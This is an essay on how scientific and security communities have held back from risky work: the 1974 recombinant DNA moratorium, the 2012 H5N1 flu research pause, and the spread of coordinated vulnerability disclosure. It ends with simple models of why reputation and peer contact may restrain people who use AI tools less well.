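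An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) met within a day of the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They had a benefit that had little to do with recombinant DNA, which was that they forced newcomers to learn safer habits. Experienced microbiologists had been horrified to see biochemistry students pour bacterial cultures down the drain. The specially weakened bacteria were less successful. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that these bacteria could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*. By then this mattered little, because the feared hazards had not appeared. By January 1980 the NIH had put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern.

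### Did everyone hold back?

Grace's finding that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although nobody enforced it, rests largely on the testimony of the people who organised it. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that everyone complied despite widespread dismay at the restrictions and at how the committee had announced them. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, repeats the claim in almost the same words. Berg and Singer knew the field well, but they also had reason to be proud of the episode. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for an American bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan claims only that nobody knows of any violation. Nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974, so a discreet violation could have gone unnoticed.

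A breach of the NIH guidelines at UCSF in 1977, two years after the moratorium had ended, gives some idea of how long a violation of the moratorium might have stayed hidden. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the United States for six months, was trying to clone the rat gene for insulin. He needed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria and multiplies there. Under the guidelines, researchers could use only plasmids that the NIH had certified.

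In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new and better plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH's director still had to certify it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there phoned Ullrich, who apparently took the approval as permission to use the plasmid. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, made the same mistake while cloning the gene for rat growth hormone. Competition probably contributed to these mistakes, since several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, sometimes working around the clock, while the NIH committee met four times a year.

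The researchers' response to the discovery is harder to excuse. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that pBR322 had no certificate, and an NIH official confirmed this to the director of Ullrich's laboratory on 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, more than six weeks after the meeting. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, but that claim does not fit these dates.

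Ullrich then cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid, and in May his superiors announced the success at a press conference without mentioning the breach. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, revealed it on 30 September, seven months after the NIH official's warning. The delay was as long as the entire 1974 moratorium. Some facts emerged much later, in a patent lawsuit.

The breach endangered nobody. The forbidden plasmid turned out to be safer than the permitted ones, and the NIH certified it that July. But Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out in the spring, while Congress was debating strict controls, it might have led to a harsher law. Fear of legislation therefore gave scientists a reason both to follow the rules and to keep quiet about violations, so the absence of publicly reported violations is somewhat weaker evidence that scientists complied.

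There is better evidence that people complied without being persuaded. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium and soon thought himself a "jackass" for it. By his own account, he still waited a couple of years before he could do the experiments he wanted. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School sat on the committee that developed the NIH guidelines and told people that the dangers were imaginary. When an environmental group found that the NIH lacked a document covering his work, investigators interviewed the researchers in his laboratory, and none said he had ever failed to follow the guidelines. The NIH still held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated.

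### Why they held back

Grace lists the small size of the field, the cooperation of funders, and the fear of liability and legislation among the factors that mattered. She is explaining the whole episode, from the first objections to the guidelines, and some of these factors came too late to explain the moratorium itself.

Liability is the clearest example. Dworkin and the other lawyers warned the scientists about it on the night before the conference ended, seven months into the moratorium. Their warnings may well explain why the scientists agreed on recommendations the next morning, but can hardly explain why the scientists had observed the moratorium since July.

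The role of funding is harder to judge. Compliance became a condition of NIH grants only after the moratorium. However, on the day Berg presented the call for a moratorium to the press, the director of the NIH promised to act promptly on its recommendations, so anyone who relied on the NIH could guess that it would disapprove of a violation. Distillations also writes that laboratories around the world suspended the work "officially or unofficially", which suggests that some researchers stopped because they were told to. The moratorium had no formal penalties in the United States, but funders may have played a part.

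Fear of legislation probably mattered from early on, although most of the direct evidence comes from Asilomar and afterwards. Brenner repeatedly warned the participants that the government would intervene if they did nothing. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978. None passed, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban in 1976 and then made the NIH guidelines local law.

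The small size of the field is the only item on the list that was clearly present throughout. Martin Rees suspects that it made agreement easier, and he thinks such an agreement would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure have grown. But members of a small field also tend to share funders, journals and training, and the effects of these advantages are hard to separate from the effect of size.

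Cook-Deegan adds the simpler reason that many scientists believed the danger might be real. He thinks they realized only later that a violation could lose them the public's trust and threaten the research. He also stresses that the halt was temporary. He compares the scientists to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps after an accident but would never accept a permanent limit on their engines. A stricter or less flexible rule would probably have led to more violations as the hazards came to look more speculative and the technique more powerful.

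Among the participants, Cohen remembered Asilomar as a "witch hunt" where people were afraid to express contrary views, and Boyer called it a nightmare. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history of the period, concludes from their accounts that fear produced the apparent consensus. If he is right, participants agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests.

These complaints concern the 1975 conference, not the moratorium, which Cohen and Boyer had both asked their colleagues to observe. They don't show that anyone held back in 1974 out of fear, but they complicate the idea that peer contact works by improving people's judgement. A colleague's question changed Berg's mind about his experiment, while hostility at the conference may have silenced others without changing their minds. Either persuasion or intimidation might stop a dangerous experiment, but a community that frightens its dissenters is less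 likely to find out when it has misjudged a risk.

### What money could and could not do

Research on embryos and fetuses allows a rough comparison. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the American government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and riskier research on fetuses. Many scientists thought this unwise, but those with federal money largely kept to the restrictions, according to Cook-Deegan. Private centres continued the work on in vitro fertilisation with patients' fees and donations, so the refusal of funds moved the research out of the government's sight.

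Companies did not depend on NIH grants, and many people expected them to ignore the recombinant DNA guidelines. But Berg told Grace that industry followed the guidelines more closely than almost any university did. His account suggests that the threat of losing funding was not the only reason people complied.

Berg thought the companies complied for more practical reasons than loyalty to the scientific community. Their laboratories and factories stood in the middle of towns, and neighbours who heard that a company was ignoring the safety rules might have picketed it or forced it to close. Companies could also afford the best containment facilities. The neighbours of an amateur working at home, however, are unlikely to know what she is doing.

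Even strong gatekeepers did not stop every researcher. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat patients with an inherited blood disease by altering their cells. His university's ethics board had been reviewing the proposal for over a year when he treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy in July 1980. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, and then used it. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished. Cline resigned as head of his department and the NIH ended several of his grants, but only after he had treated the patients.

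Cook-Deegan concludes that restrictions on research generally work well but that isolated individuals may violate them. That level of compliance is enough when harm builds up from many people's actions, but not when one person can cause it alone. Cline's experiments put only two patients at risk, so the scientific community could learn from the episode without wider harm.

### Berg's second thoughts

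Berg did not always sound sure that he had been right to speak out. When the television journalist Jim Lehrer asked him in March 1977 whether he had any regrets, Berg replied that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would answer "if I had to do it over again". He was then spending much of his time fighting proposals in Congress and city councils. He called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous" in a letter to a senator.

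Berg's view of the decision improved with time. In 1995 he and Singer wrote that scientists had benefited from being open and cautious, and that the country had avoided restrictive legislation. In 2004 he put the public's trust first among what the scientists had gained.

But in a 2008 essay, described in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, he doubted that such a conference could take place again. He told Grace in an interview that Asilomar had worked because scientists urgently needed a solution and because ethical, religious and political concerns did not get in the way. Such concerns had defeated similar efforts on genetically modified food and embryonic stem cells. Baltimore agreed that the method suited scientific questions, though he thought it might help with decisions about publishing dangerous research on viruses, including influenza.

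Ethical and political concerns did not hinder agreement in 1975 partly because the organisers had excluded genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons from the agenda. This complicates the two men's explanation, because a small group can agree more easily when it chooses what to discuss.

### The flu researchers' pause

Unlike Berg, the influenza researchers had already done their most controversial experiments when they stopped. H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Madison, Wisconsin, wanted to know whether that could change. They worked with ferrets, because influenza affects ferrets and spreads among them much as it does in humans.

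Both groups needed only a few genetic changes to produce viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The results suggested that similar viruses could arise in nature. They did not prove that the viruses would spread among people, and the ferrets that caught them through the air did not die of the infection. Supporters thought the work would help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published methods to make one.

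Both studies were published while the pause was still in force. The American government's advisers had wanted the journals to leave out the details, but they changed their minds in March 2012 after reading revised versions. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, which made the methods permanently public.

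The pause lasted just over a year instead of the promised 60 days. In January 2013, 40 scientists announced its end in *Science* and *Nature*. They argued that work should resume in countries that had decided on the conditions for it. Researchers in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, still had to wait because the American government had not finished its framework for deciding which H5N1 studies to fund. It published the framework the following month.

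The signatories appear to have given up nothing lasting. They lost a year, which matters a good deal to a student or a junior researcher on a short contract, and the pause lasted six times as long as they had promised. But they had already obtained their main results, they published them during the pause, and they did not renounce any line of research. They also decided for themselves when to stop and, except where they needed American funding, when to start again. The episode is good evidence that competitors will accept a delay, but much weaker evidence about whether they would abandon work they valued.

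The 2012 pause did not settle the dispute, and from 2014 governments took over. That summer, American federal laboratories had several accidents involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily. The halt lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system under which officials reviewed risky proposals before funding them. The reviewers later allowed both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to continue.

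A broader American policy, announced in May 2024, was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an order to suspend federal funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. He gave them 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new one. The order also required officials to develop a plan for research done without federal funding, which grant conditions cannot restrict, just as they could not restrict the private fertility clinics.

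The voluntary pause thus gave way to a series of decisions by the research's funders, and after 2013 no one relied on the researchers' restraint alone. The pause was still useful because it stopped the work faster than officials could have and gave governments time to write their first rules.

### How the pauses compare

Scientists have since tried to act much earlier. In December 2024, 38 of them asked in *Science* that researchers not try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. The signatories feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such an organism and that it could spread unchecked among people, animals and plants. Some had been working towards one themselves,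 including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave it up. They thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so few people have had to give up an experiment they could actually perform. In 2025, discussion at the Asilomar anniversary meeting and elsewhere turned to how early in the chain of research to stop, since individual mirror molecules may be useful as medicines. The call is voluntary and has not yet been tested by a competitor who can build the organism and wants to.

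The pauses of 1974 and 2012 did face such people. They differed in several ways that affect how much one can learn from them.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1 influenza, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | 11 signed the call, and about 140 met at Asilomar | 39 signed at the start and 40 at the end |
| Cost of holding back | Early use of a powerful new method | A delay to further experiments after the main results |
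| Duration | Seven months, followed by NIH rules | Just over a year, instead of 60 days |
| Money | Mostly the NIH, which welcomed the call | Largely public agencies, and the American ones joined the pause |
| Laboratories | Universities and research institutes | A few institutions with high-security facilities |
| Publication | Leading journals printed the call | Journals and two governments negotiated over the papers, which appeared during the pause |

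The 1974 moratorium is the more impressive of the two because the scientists gave up the chance to be first with a new method that many laboratories could afford to use. The flu researchers had already been first with their work when they paused it in 2012. That work also required expensive high-security laboratories, so very few people could have broken the pause.

Both groups were also small enough for luck to play a part. Suppose about 140 people could have broken the moratorium, each had the same independent chance of doing so, and none did. If that chance had been about 2%, there would still have been a one in twenty chance that nobody broke it. For the 39 flu researchers, the corresponding rate is about 7%. The true rates may have been far lower, but we cannot tell from these two episodes. Among a million people, a rate of 2% would mean 20,000 defectors.

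Norms certainly had some effect in both cases. In 1974, scientists who thought the danger was imaginary held back before any funder made it a condition and without any law requiring it. Companies later followed the guidelines even though they didn't need the NIH's money. Gatekeepers alone don't easily explain either fact. The history of in vitro fertilisation also suggests that a gatekeeper achieves less when people see little reason for its rule, whether or not it funds them.

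There is much less evidence that norms hold without gatekeepers. It comes from seven months in 1974 and 1975, when the main funder had already sided with the organisers. In 2012 the American funders promised to keep to the pause from the first day, so that case does not show whether the researchers would have held back on their own. In both fields, when restraint had to last for years, it depended on rules that someone could enforce by withholding money.

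Norms probably stopped the work quickly, and gatekeepers then kept the restraint going. The small expert communities did succeed, but under conditions that limit what their success implies for AI users. Their members had colleagues who could question them, and nearly all of them also needed a grant, a laboratory and a journal. Neither pause shows whether restraint holds when people can do the work without any of these.

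## How private reporting of software flaws spread to strangers

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is probably the best candidate for a norm of restraint that has already spread from a small community to strangers. Thousands of people in dozens of countries had adopted it before AI tools became common, even though people who look for software flaws rarely need a grant or a special laboratory and can publish what they find on a mailing list without asking an editor.

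### From private report to publication

The process starts when somebody discovers a vulnerability, a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use to do harm. The finder reports it privately to the company that makes the product, called the vendor, or to the product's maintainer if no company makes it. The vendor's staff confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and write and test a fix, usually a software patch. The vendor and the finder then publish the flaw and the fix together, normally with credit to the finder, and users install the patch. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, divides this process into six phases, from discovery to deployment.

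Between the report and publication, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. A finder who cannot reach the vendor can ask a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, to try. When CERT/CC accepts a case, it typically plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists good reasons for publishing sooner, including evidence that attackers are already using the flaw and a vendor that does not respond or denies that the flaw exists.

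Private reporting requires much less of people than a moratorium does. The biologists of 1974 put off experiments they wanted to do, without knowing when they could start. Someone who finds a software flaw has already done the work and gives up a few weeks or months of publicity. She keeps the right to publish and usually knows the date in advance. She also has some power over the vendor, which knows its customers will learn of the flaw whether or not a fix is ready, so she can wait without trusting the vendor's good intentions.

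There is some evidence that publicity pushes vendors to fix flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The second finding is a problem for the norm of private reporting because it suggests that finders who refuse to wait get faster fixes, although users are exposed until the patch arrives.

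Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a later study of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The study found that releasing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies. It examined corporate network security and working attack code, which is more dangerous than a description of a flaw. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a vendor may hurry to avoid embarrassment even if its customers are no quicker to protect themselves.

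### From a quarrel to a routine

The norm began between groups that were often at odds. In the 1980s hackers, people who enjoyed breaking into computer systems, mostly shared what they found with each other. In the mid-1990s, after a series of arrests, some began telling vendors about flaws instead. Goerzen and Coleman describe in *Hacking Security* how vendors often dismissed these flaws as "theoretical" and told customers that the hackers were the only threat.

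Some hackers responded with full disclosure, publishing the details of flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where anyone, including attackers, could read them. They hoped the risk would force vendors to act and the details would help system administrators protect themselves. Others released tools that made the flaws hard to ignore. The group Cult of the Dead Cow, for example, published a program that could control Windows computers remotely, with or without their users' consent. In the early 2000s, a rival movement called anti-security argued that knowledge of flaws should stay in the hacker underground, and some of its members attacked the computers of hackers who had become security professionals.

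The compromise came partly from individuals writing down their own rules. A hacker known as rain forest puppy published *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) in June 2000, after vendors had complained that people who found flaws never gave them a chance or had broken some unwritten standard of notice. He said that others could do as they liked. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), which followed more than 400 suggestions, gave the software's maintainer five working days to reply and then asked for an update at least every five days. The finder could publish if the maintainer went silent, but a maintainer who cooperated could expect as much time as the fix reasonably needed.

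The policy treated credit as the finder's main reward and strongly discouraged asking for money, which could look like extortion. It also stated that maintainers who wanted more than five days were not, strictly speaking, entitled to any. Anyone could adopt the policy by linking to it in their first email to the maintainer. This gave two strangers the same written expectations without requiring either to join a group.

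That October, CERT/CC adopted its own rule. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the report, with or without a patch, unless special circumstances justified another date. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days. At the time, large companies were also hiring the hackers they had denounced, and the two sides developed coordinated disclosure policies together.

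Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, later made a 90-day deadline well known. Sophos' *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak* places this between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and reports them to vendors. A vendor that expects to narrowly miss Project Zero's deadline can ask for 14 more days. Under the rules in Willis (2020), the team publishes the flaw on day 90 even if the fix arrived earlier, unless both sides agree otherwise. One aim was to get more users to install patches.

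International standards also cover disclosure (ISO/IEC 29147) and how vendors handle reports internally (ISO/IEC 30111). Both rest on the idea that coordination benefits everyone involved, according to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey report from a working group that a US government agency convened. But 76% of the more experienced companies surveyed had drawn mainly on their own staff to develop procedures, and smaller shares had looked to international standards. The informal policies may have mattered more. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, lists rain forest puppy, CERT/CC and Google among the inspirations for its *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

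Laws changed more slowly. Testing a company's software without permission can be a crime, so reporting a flaw privately may mean admitting to one. In the same NTIA survey, 60% of finders cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish people who report in good faith. France created one in 2016, but it covers only those who report exclusively to the national cybersecurity agency, as HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* explains. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but this policy does not stop companies from suing. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further in one respect by requiring manufacturers to have a disclosure policy by December 2027.

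These promises have not removed the fear. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) report that half of the security researchers and journalists in their pilot survey had received at least one legal threat. People who have been threatened are more likely to answer a survey about threats, so the true share may be lower.

### How many people took part

The best figures come from companies that run bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. HackerOne, one of the largest, had more than 70,000 registered users in 2016. Over 11,000 had submitted a report, and over 3,500 had received thanks or a reward, according to HackerOne's *2016 Bug Bounty Hacker Report*. A few years later it had more than 300,000 users, about one in ten of whom had found something to report, according to Duo's *Taking Hype Out of Bug Bounty Programs*. Over a million people had registered by the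 time HackerOne published *The 2021 Hacker Report*.

Registration is free, and HackerOne benefits from large totals because it sells access to its crowd. Before AI tools became common, the number of active finders was more likely in the tens of thousands, which is still a few hundred times the attendance at Asilomar. The finders were also a less professional group. In the 2021 report, 82% described themselves as part-time hackers and 55% were under 25.

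Of the 414 finders who answered the NTIA survey, 92% generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, 4% typically went public, and 4% typically told nobody. About half did their research independently, and 17% called themselves accidental finders. However, the organisers recruited people through the press, social media and their own contacts, and warned that respondents probably already knew the subject. People who had never heard of coordinated disclosure had little reason to take part, so 92% is probably too high for finders in general.

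More than a quarter of the respondents had at some point published a flaw because a vendor missed a timeline. This was often consistent with the norm, since policies such as rain forest puppy's allow finders to publish in that case, but it means that finders' patience depends on how vendors behave. While 95% of respondents expected to be told when the vendor had resolved the problem, only 58% were told.

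Vendors usually met Project Zero's deadline. By February 2015 they had fixed 154 of the team's bugs, 85% of them within 90 days, according to Google (2015). For bugs both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014, the figure was 95%. Vendors fixed 346 of the bugs reported from 2019 to 2021, 84% of them by day 90, 10% in the two-week extension and 5% later, according to Schoen (2022). Eight more were overdue and unfixed, and including these, vendors met the deadline or the extension about 93% of the time. The average fix took 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 and 52 for those reported in 2021.

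Schoen warns that vendors may prioritize Project Zero's reports because they trust the team's work and know it will publish. An unknown amateur reporting a flaw for the first time has neither advantage and should expect vendors to give the report less priority.

Some open-source projects have managed with much shorter embargoes. Organisations that distribute versions of Linux, a free operating system, share advance warnings of flaws on a private mailing list. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes there to 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. Openwall (2025) counted 44 embargoed reports to the list from January to July 2025, with a median embargo of seven days and a maximum of 20. When Openwall belatedly compiled the figures for 2023, it found that administrative failures had kept several reports secret far beyond the limit.

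### Why strangers went along with it

The strongest case that this norm had already scaled starts with reputation. A bounty platform attaches a record of past reports to a username, so even a teenager whom nobody at a company has met can have a reputation to lose. Among HackerOne's users who reported flaws to unpaid programmes, 57% did so partly to build their reputation on the platform. Users can also benefit from the same record with more than one company. Ellis and Stevens find in *Bounty Everything* that platforms now organise the vast majority of bounty work, and *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few large firms increasingly dominate it. This concentration gives platforms a good deal of power over finders' working conditions, but it also makes it harder for someone who behaves badly in one programme to start afresh in another.

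Finders who waited could also expect credit, and sometimes a bounty that they would normally forfeit by publishing early. Money seems to have mattered less than acknowledgement or communication. Only 15% of the NTIA respondents expected payment, while 53% expected acknowledgement and 70% expected regular communication. Money mattered more to HackerOne's users, as one would expect of people who had chosen to join a bounty platform, and 76% gave it as a motive.

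Occasional finders earned most of the bounties in a study of Facebook's bounty programme and 61 programmes on HackerOne, summarised in Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019). People who sold fewer than ten bugs earned 2,523 bounties, about 61% of the total, while the 7% of participants who sold ten or more earned 1,622. Trail of Bits, a consultancy that competes with bounty programmes for business, stresses how much the most prolific few contributed. The occasional finders had weaker ties to any programme but still reported privately.

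The norm could also work despite many violations. A leaked flaw usually endangers the users of one product until they install a fix, so most of the harm adds up one leak at a time, and a norm that 92% of finders follow prevents much of it.

One leak is enough to end an embargo's secrecy. Embargoes are workable because few people know of any given flaw. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, ten people will keep the secret about 90% of the time, and a hundred people only about 37% of the time. Coordinated disclosure spread to tens of thousands of people largely by dividing them into thousands of very small groups, each with its own secret and end date, so no one ever had to rely on all of them at once.

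### Leaks and sales

Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, were an exception to this pattern. They let a program read data it should not have been able to reach, and they affected most of the world's computers. A Project Zero researcher reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other teams found them independently. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the report, although Project Zero usually allowed 90 days.

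The fixes required changes to operating systems, so many more organisations had to know. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a large and poorly explained change. On 2 January the technology news site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips. The companies went public the next day, six days ahead of schedule. They had not warned some smaller operating-system projects, which had to start work on their defences after the news was out.

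This undermines the claim that a leak harms the users of only one product. The embargo may also have failed without anyone betraying it, since people could work out the secret from the repairs. Rain forest puppy had anticipated something similar in 2000, when he argued that announcing a problem without its details was futile because other researchers would find it and might not follow his policy. Still, competing companies and several research teams had kept an extremely valuable secret for seven months, and it came out only six days early. Embargoes seem to work badly for flaws that take very many people to fix, but such flaws are rare.

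Some finders sell flaws to governments and other buyers who can use them in attacks, and keep them secret from the only people who could fix them. In 2019 one buyer raised its top price for an attack on Apple's iPhone software to $2 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*. By comparison, the seven most successful participants in Facebook's programme earned an average of about $34,000 a year.

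The comparison exaggerates the temptation, because hardly any flaws are worth $2 million and most finders could not produce one that was. Trail of Bits knew of no evidence that researchers shop around between vendors and attackers, and considered the choice mostly a moral one. This is weak reassurance, since a secret sale leaves little evidence. *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* (Lemos, 2015) describes a study suggesting that paying finders to disclose privately works best for using up the supply of easy-to-find flaws. The norm of private reporting has the least financial support for the flaws that are hardest to find and attract the highest prices.

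People who found flaws probably kept them to themselves more often than they sold them. Half of the hackers in HackerOne's 2021 report had at some time not disclosed a bug. Of those, 27% said there was no channel for reporting it, another 27% said the company had been unresponsive or difficult, and 19% said nobody had offered a bounty. Better reporting channels might bring in many of these bugs, but urging finders to be more responsible would leave most of the problem unsolved.

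### What people with AI tools would keep and lose

Someone who finds her first flaw with an AI model's help can follow the same written policies as anyone else, and she can use the model to understand them. She can set a deadline, ask for credit and publish if the vendor ignores her. She doesn't need to be a professional to benefit from a safe harbour where one exists. Most flaws she finds will still endanger only the users of one product, so the norm can work even if some people like her break it.

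Reputation would work less well. It restrains people who expect to report again, and a person who tries a tool for one weekend may never return. Platforms could give newcomers fewer privileges until they have a record, as invitation-only bounty programmes already do. That protects the programmes' staff but doesn't stop an excluded newcomer from publishing elsewhere.

She would be more likely to lose the vendor's attention. Reading reports was already a burden when finding a plausible flaw took some skill. HackerOne's *The Hacker-Powered Security Report 2018* (2018) claimed that 80% of submissions on its platform were valid, but Trail of Bits cites a figure of only 4–5% eligible for payment in the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub. A valid report may be ineligible because it duplicates an earlier one or falls outside a programme's rules, but staff still have to read it. If AI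 tools produce reports faster than maintainers can answer them, as many maintainers complained in 2026, more finders will reach their deadlines without a reply. They may then publish under the norm, so it could stop protecting users even if every finder obeyed it.

Embargoes also depend on nobody else finding the same flaw. That was reasonable to expect when finding one took weeks of expert work. If thousands of people point similar models at the same program, several may find the same flaw within days, and the embargo binds only those who agreed to it. Shorter embargoes would reduce this risk, and the Linux distributors had shown that a week can be enough when the people writing the fix are ready to start.

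## What membership, reputation and peer contact do

People who look for software flaws have looser ties to each other than the biologists had, but most have some. They may have a small reputation attached to a username on a bounty platform, or link to a written policy to show a stranger which rules they accept. Someone working alone with an AI model may have neither. Membership, reputation and peer contact do different things, so how much that person loses depends on what each one does.

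Membership determines whom a norm applies to. A biologist who read the 1974 call for a moratorium in a leading journal knew that it applied to people like her. She also knew that her competitors read the same journals and could assume that she did too. Philosophers call this common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It matters most to people who will wait only if others do. Two rivals may both be willing to hold back, but if each suspects that the other has never heard of the moratorium, each has a reason to go ahead. A private letter to each would work less well than a public one, because neither would know about the other's letter.

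A member of a small field can also estimate how many other people could do the same experiment. She needs that number to judge how much to discount her own optimism about it.

Membership alone doesn't give anyone a reason to comply, since a person can know that a rule covers her and still ignore it. Some experiments in Kampala, Uganda, described in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), suggest that membership works largely by making people answerable to each other. Participants decided how much to give to another person. They gave substantially more to members of their own ethnic group when recipients could see who was giving, but were equally generous to their own group and to others when recipients could not. The experimenters concluded that people feared punishment from within their group, and found little sign that they cared more about its members.

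Another study, of schools in western Kenya, found that school committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who were behind on their fees, and that the schools had less money and worse facilities. Giving away small sums and paying school fees are very different from dangerous research, but both studies suggest that a shared identity achieves little unless members can see what the others do and respond to it.

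### What a person has to lose

Reputation gives people something to lose. A person who considers only her own interests will hold back if

G < p × L

where G is her gain from acting alone, p is the chance that others detect it, and L is her loss if they do. The numbers in this table are invented, and the gains and losses are in arbitrary units.

| | Gain (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Loss if detected (L) | Expected loss (p × L) |
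|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured researcher | 50 | 40% | 500 | 200 |
| Anonymous AI user | 5 | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |

The researcher has a secure job, but she could still lose her grants and her colleagues' trust. Her expected loss is four times her gain, so she waits. The anonymous user would gain only a tenth as much, but her expected loss is even smaller, so she goes ahead. To deter her, the chance of detection would have to rise above 10%, or the loss above 500. A loss that large is hard to impose on someone whose only stake is an account she can replace.

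The difference in what the two people want matters more than the exact figures. Scientists usually benefit from an experiment through recognition, which requires them to reveal what they did. Someone who acts out of curiosity, or to solve her own problem, gets what she wants even if nobody finds out.

### When people accept the loss

The condition leaves out any concern for other people. In the unilateralist's curse, the person who acts believes that she is doing good. If B is the value she places on the benefit she expects for others, she holds back only if

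G + B < p × L

Suppose the tenured researcher thinks her experiment could help prevent a pandemic and puts B at 1,000. An expected loss of 200 no longer deters her, and the penalty would have to be more than five times as large. The people with the highest estimates of B are the most likely to have overestimated it, so sanctions are weakest against the well-meaning mistakes that a deference norm is supposed to prevent.

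Some people have accepted large losses. Daniel Ellsberg expected to spend the rest of his life in prison when he leaked the Pentagon Papers. Martin Cline risked his position and grants by treating two patients without approval, presumably because he thought he was helping them.

Peer contact works by changing the estimate of B. Pollack's objection led Berg to reconsider the risk, though it carried no penalty. If the researcher's figure of 1,000 rests on a misreading, a colleague who points this out may reduce it to zero, and then the ordinary risk to her reputation is enough to stop her. Contact can also help with careless people who have not estimated anything, such as the callers who had to ask Berg for materials and then heard his doubts.

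Even if peer contact stopped nine in ten of the people about to make a mistake, the rest could still be enough to cause the kind of harm that one person can cause alone. People also choose whom to ask, and an enthusiast may choose another enthusiast.

Advice has to come before the act to be useful, but a sanction can deter the next person even if it comes long afterwards. Well-meaning people with no professional reputation would probably make fewer mistakes if they had someone to consult beforehand than if they faced a threat of later exposure, especially if they do not believe that anyone will trace the act to them.

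### Cooperation among strangers

Economists have studied whether people who rarely meet the same partner twice can still keep each other honest. They usually model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) analyses communities whose members keep changing partners. It gives an example in which members can sustain cooperation even though each person knows only her own experience. It also shows that they can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each person carries a label, "such as reputation, membership, or licence", that the community updates systematically.

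In the first result, cheating spreads by contagion. Everyone cooperates until someone cheats them, and then cheats everyone they meet. A person who cheats one stranger therefore starts a chain of cheating that eventually comes back to her, even though nobody knows who began it. If the number of cheaters doubled each round, cheating would take about 20 rounds to spread through a million people. The threat of collapse deters only people who care enough about what happens that far ahead.

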